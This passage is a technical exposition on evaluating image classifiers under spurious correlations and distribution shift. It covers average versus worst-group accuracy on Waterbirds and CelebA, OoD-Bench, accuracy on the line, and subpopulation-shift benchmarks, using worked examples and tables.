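If $\alpha_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training data and its accuracy changes by $\Delta_g$, the usual average for Waterbirds changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{average}}=\sum_g\alpha_g\,\Delta_g.$$

The table applies this to an invented network and two ways of improving it.

| Group | Share of training images | Original network | Better on the majority | Better on waterbirds on land |
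|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 93% | 97% | 93% |
| Average | | 95.0% | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| Worst group | | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The first improvement raises average accuracy by 2.3 points and does not change worst-group accuracy. With the second, the model correctly classifies another 30% of the waterbirds on land, but average accuracy rises by only 0.35 points. A loss of half a point on landbirds on land would cancel that gain in the average.

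If every test image counts equally instead, the first improvement adds 1.2 points and the second adds 3.3. Two papers can therefore rank the same two networks in opposite orders by "average accuracy".

A high average accuracy also doesn't rule out complete failure on one group. When groups are weighted by their share of the training set, a network that misclassifies every waterbird on land can still average up to 98.8% on Waterbirds, and one that misclassifies every blond man can average up to 99.1% on CelebA.

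### OoD-Bench: two kinds of shift, two rankings

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues asked whether algorithms that handle diversity shift also handle correlation shift. They first had to estimate both shifts from images, without a list of the features involved.

The researchers trained a network to tell training images from test images and gave it each image's label, so that it could use changes in how a feature relates to the label as well as changes in how often the feature occurs. They then estimated how densely the training and test images fill the space of the network's eight-number summaries. Regions where either density is practically zero count toward diversity shift, while regions where both are clearly positive count toward correlation shift, according to how much the label frequencies there differ between training and test images.

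| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (rebuilt subset) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |

NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles in many settings. Ye and colleagues used four of these settings. In their training set, most vehicles are on snow or a beach and most animals are in a forest or on grass, and the test set reverses these pairings.

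The sizes of these estimates are less reliable than the division into two kinds. If colour, gender and setting are treated as the only spurious features in Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO respectively, the definition and the way the researchers built the datasets give true correlation shifts of 0.75, 0.44 and 0.86. The estimates for all three are too low, and the one for NICO is less than a third of the true value. For Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the estimated diversity shift is 1.07, above the theoretical maximum of 1. The method classed ImageNet-R as mostly correlation shift, although the dataset consists of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, which sounds like diversity shift.

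Ye and colleagues then tested ERM and 15 other algorithms on four datasets of the first kind (PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and Camelyon17) and three of the second kind. An algorithm scored +1 on a dataset if it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it did worse by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table shows a selection.

| Algorithm | Diversity shift: average accuracy | Score | Correlation shift: average accuracy | Score |
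|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC (hides the most used features) | 71.1% | +2 | 61.4% | −1 |
| MMD (aligns features across domains) | 69.7% | +2 | 68.5% | −1 |
| SagNet (discourages use of image style) | 70.4% | +1 | 62.0% | −2 |
| ERM | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% | 0 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 73.0% | 0 |
| VREx (evens out losses across domains) | 70.0% | −1 | 71.7% | +1 |
| Group DRO | 68.9% | −1 | 63.7% | +1 |

No algorithm had a positive score on both kinds of shift. Across the 15 algorithms other than ERM, the correlation between the two scores was about −0.1, so an algorithm's score on one kind was practically useless for predicting its score on the other.

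The scoring is crude, however. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so a lead of 0.1 points there earned SagNet a full +1. MMD trailed ERM by 4 points on TerraIncognita and beat it by 21 on Colored MNIST, but each result counted as one dataset, so MMD's averages and scores point in opposite directions.

Success on one shortcut did not carry over to another either. IRM scored 60.2% on Colored MNIST, where ERM scored 29.9%, but its 85.4% on CelebA was below ERM's 87.2%. No algorithm beat ERM on CelebA by more than 0.3 points. These CelebA figures are averages over four groups of equal size, so with an average of 87.2%, the worst-group accuracy could be anywhere from 49% to 87%. A method could therefore have helped or harmed the blond men without much change in its average.

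### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers take this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are flawed because the shortcuts don't change enough in their test data to do harm.

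According to an earlier paper from the same project, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark needs test data in which the link between shortcut and label either reverses or becomes much weaker.

A small calculation illustrates how much weaker. Suppose that two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common and that a classifier receives two independent noisy readings, each with standard deviation 1. The core reading has mean $y$. The shortcut reading has mean $1.5y$ in training and $sy$ at test time. The most accurate classifier for the training data adds the core reading to 1.5 times the shortcut reading and predicts the sign of the sum. Its test accuracy is

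$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+1.5\,s}{\sqrt{3.25}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that ignores the shortcut scores $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, in training and testing alike.

| Shortcut strength at test time ($s$) | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (as in training) | 96% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 84% |
| 0 | 71% | 84% |
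| −1.5 (reversed) | 24% | 84% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate on the test distribution at a shortcut strength of about 0.54. Above that, the classifier that relies on the shortcut is more accurate on both the training and the test distribution, so a benchmark of this kind would rank the two in the wrong order for anyone who wants to avoid the shortcut. At $s=0$, the setting closest to the balanced Waterbirds test set, the order is right.

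Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift satisfies their conditions for exposing reliance on shortcuts. They also audited existing datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. The team also warns, according to the same article, that averaging results across datasets can hide important differences. For example, SAM had a higher average than ERM on DomainBed but did worse on TerraIncognita.

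Other papers distinguish the benchmarks in the same way. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that in the usual domain generalization datasets, the features specific to a domain do not themselves predict the class. A network may do worse when a familiar style is missing, but not because it used that style to predict the class. Conversely, *Spawrious* (2023) notes that Waterbirds and CelebA contain shortcuts but no unseen test domain. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) classifies the shortcuts in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds as simple and strongly shifting, and shifts of the DomainBed type as subtle and involving many features at once.

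DomainBed is still useful despite this criticism. Someone who expects new image styles, but no change in which cues predict the label, has good reason to care about the gains from SWAD and DiWA.

A single test set can also show accuracy on the line overall while containing groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for such groups and found some that contained more than half of the test images.

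Accuracy on the whole test set is again a weighted average of accuracy on its parts. Suppose each extra point of accuracy on familiar data goes with a loss of 0.5 points on 60% of the test images and a gain of 2 points on the other 40%. Accuracy on the whole test set then rises by $0.6\times(-0.5)+0.4\times2=0.5$ points, even though it falls on most of the images. A search through many possible subsets will find some that fit by chance, so the negative trend alone would be weak evidence. But some of the subsets are large and their images share recognisable content, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

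### Ten thousand models under subpopulation shift

The DomainBed tests contain no minority groups. Yang and colleagues studied such groups directly in *Change is Hard*, training more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets that include photographs, online comments, chest X-rays and clinical notes.

They distinguish four basic types of subpopulation shift. Spurious correlation and attribute imbalance are the two described earlier. In class imbalance, some labels are rare in training. In attribute generalization, some attribute values are missing from training altogether. Half of the 12 datasets mix several types. To measure how far an attribute $A$ predicts the label $Y$, Yang and colleagues use normalized mutual information,

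$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where $I$ is the information that one variable gives about the other and $H$ is entropy. The measure is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. The group sizes in the training sets give about 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA. The two standard shortcut benchmarks therefore differ greatly in how strong the shortcut is overall, even though both have a small group that it misleads.

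The methods Yang and colleagues tested consistently improved worst-group accuracy only under spurious correlation and class imbalance. To find out where the gains come from, they balanced the training of either the features or the final classifier. Worst-group accuracy changed by the following number of points relative to no balancing.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
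|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For shortcuts, nearly all of the benefit came from the final classifier, as in the last-layer retraining experiments. Averaging and SAM involve no balancing, so these results give no reason to expect similar gains from either method.

Of the methods tested, Mixup is perhaps the most like averaging and SAM, because it is a general technique for improving accuracy and ignores groups. It trains on blends of pairs of images. Without any group labels, Mixup reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM. On CelebA, the difference was much smaller, with 57.8% for Mixup and 57.6% for ERM. Across all 12 datasets, Mixup and ERM averaged 60.0% and 59.9%. Testing Mixup on Waterbirds alone would therefore have overstated its benefit, and the same could happen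 with SAM.

Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA are also only weakly correlated. Across the 16 methods with distinct scores in this setting, the correlation is about 0.3. Excluding last-layer retraining, which did well on both benchmarks, lowers it to about 0.1.

#### Which scores rise with worst-group accuracy

Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rises linearly with "adjusted accuracy", the accuracy on a test set with equal-sized groups. Part of this relation follows from the definition, because adjusted accuracy is an average that includes the worst group. With four groups, raising only the worst group's accuracy by 20 points raises adjusted accuracy by 5.

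Worst-case precision, by contrast, fell as worst-group accuracy rose. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. The invented CelebA results below use the group sizes of the standard test set and show how this can happen.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on blond women | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on blond men (worst group before) | 45% | 90% |
| Accuracy on women who are not blond | 96% | 90% |
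| Accuracy on men who are not blond | 99% | 90% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 81% | 90% |
| Accuracy over all test images | 95% | 90% |
| Precision for "blond" | 82% | 58% |

Worst-group accuracy doubles, but non-blond people outnumber blond people more than six to one, so even a modest rise in the error rate for non-blond people produces many false predictions of "blond". In medical diagnosis, these would be false alarms. A method with lower worst-group accuracy may therefore have better precision, so worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to decide which model is preferable.

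Yang and colleagues also tested average accuracy as a criterion for when to stop training. On six datasets, they compared the worst-group accuracy of the chosen checkpoint with that of the best one available.

| Checkpoint chosen by | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | −18.6 points | −30.9 points | −1.9 points | −15.0 points |
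| Highest accuracy on the worst class | −5.0 points | −0.4 points | −1.5 points | −1.8 points |

Average and worst-group accuracy don't always rise together, so choosing a model by its average accuracy can mean lower worst-group accuracy. The loss was small on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training images, but it was 31 points on CheXpert, where the smallest group makes up 0.3%. This may also matter for weight averaging, because SWAD uses the average validation loss to decide which checkpoints to include. Accuracy on the worst class needs no group labels and would be an easy alternative to try.

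### Slower shortcuts, more groups and more classes

Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes and four groups, and networks learn the shortcuts in both early in training. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) covers harder cases. Joshi, Xue and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on five datasets to compare eight methods that target the worst group with an ERM baseline.

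SpuCoSun, one of their new datasets, has four classes and 16 groups. It comes in two versions, one with a varied shortcut that networks learn slowly and one with a uniform shortcut that they learn quickly. In both versions, networks still learn the shortcut before the core feature. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Slow shortcut | Fast shortcut |
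|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.3% (96.0%) | 21.9% (96.7%) |
| JTT | 55.8% (88.8%) | 63.5% (85.1%) |
| SPARE | 62.2% (80.3%) | 66.3% (79.1%) |
| EIIL | 65.9% (76.1%) | 64.4% (79.0%) |
| Last-layer retraining | 67.3% (79.9%) | 68.2% (80.1%) |
| Group balancing | 69.9% (79.1%) | 64.4% (78.1%) |

ERM has the highest average accuracy and by far the lowest worst-group accuracy in both versions. Every other method in the table has higher worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy is at least 7 points lower than ERM's.

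ERM had a larger gap between average and worst-group accuracy with the fast shortcut (75 points) than with the slow one (67). Joshi and colleagues conclude that slow shortcuts are harder for methods that guess the groups from an ordinary network's behaviour. Their results support this for JTT, whose gap was 33 points with the slow shortcut and 22 with the fast one, and for SPARE (18 and 13). But EIIL, which also infers groups, had a smaller gap with the slow shortcut (10 points) than with the fast one (15).

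All the methods did poorly at closing the gap on datasets with more groups. On datasets with the same number of groups but more classes, the methods that raised worst-group accuracy most tended to lose more average accuracy. These comparisons are less controlled than the one between the two versions of SpuCoSun, because the datasets also differ in their images and tasks.

Some of the widening of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy with more groups is statistical, because the lowest of 16 noisy measurements tends to be lower than the lowest of four. If every group had the same true accuracy and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the lowest score would average about 3 points below the true accuracy with four groups and about 5 with 16. This effect is far too small to explain ERM's gaps, but it could matter when two methods differ by a few points.

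### Association and cause

These studies show how average and worst-group accuracy correlate across a given collection of networks, but not how one network's worst-group accuracy would change if a researcher raised its average accuracy some other way.

The direction of the association between average and worst-group accuracy depends on how the networks differ. Izmailov and colleagues found that architectures with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy. Better features could raise both scores in such comparisons. On SpuCoSun, the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to minority groups, and the association is negative. This does not mean that lowering average accuracy helps minority groups, since a badly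 trained network can easily score low on both.

Averaging raises the average by cancelling disagreements between networks, so neither trend predicts its effect on the worst group.

*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives more direct evidence about ensembles by examining individual test images. It distinguishes cues that point to one wrong class, such as a sea background that suggests "ship", from weak spurious correlations, in which a cue is associated with several classes. Ensembling helped on the images with weak spurious correlations, probably because errors cancel more easily when they are spread over several classes, as suggested for Hidayat's new backgrounds.
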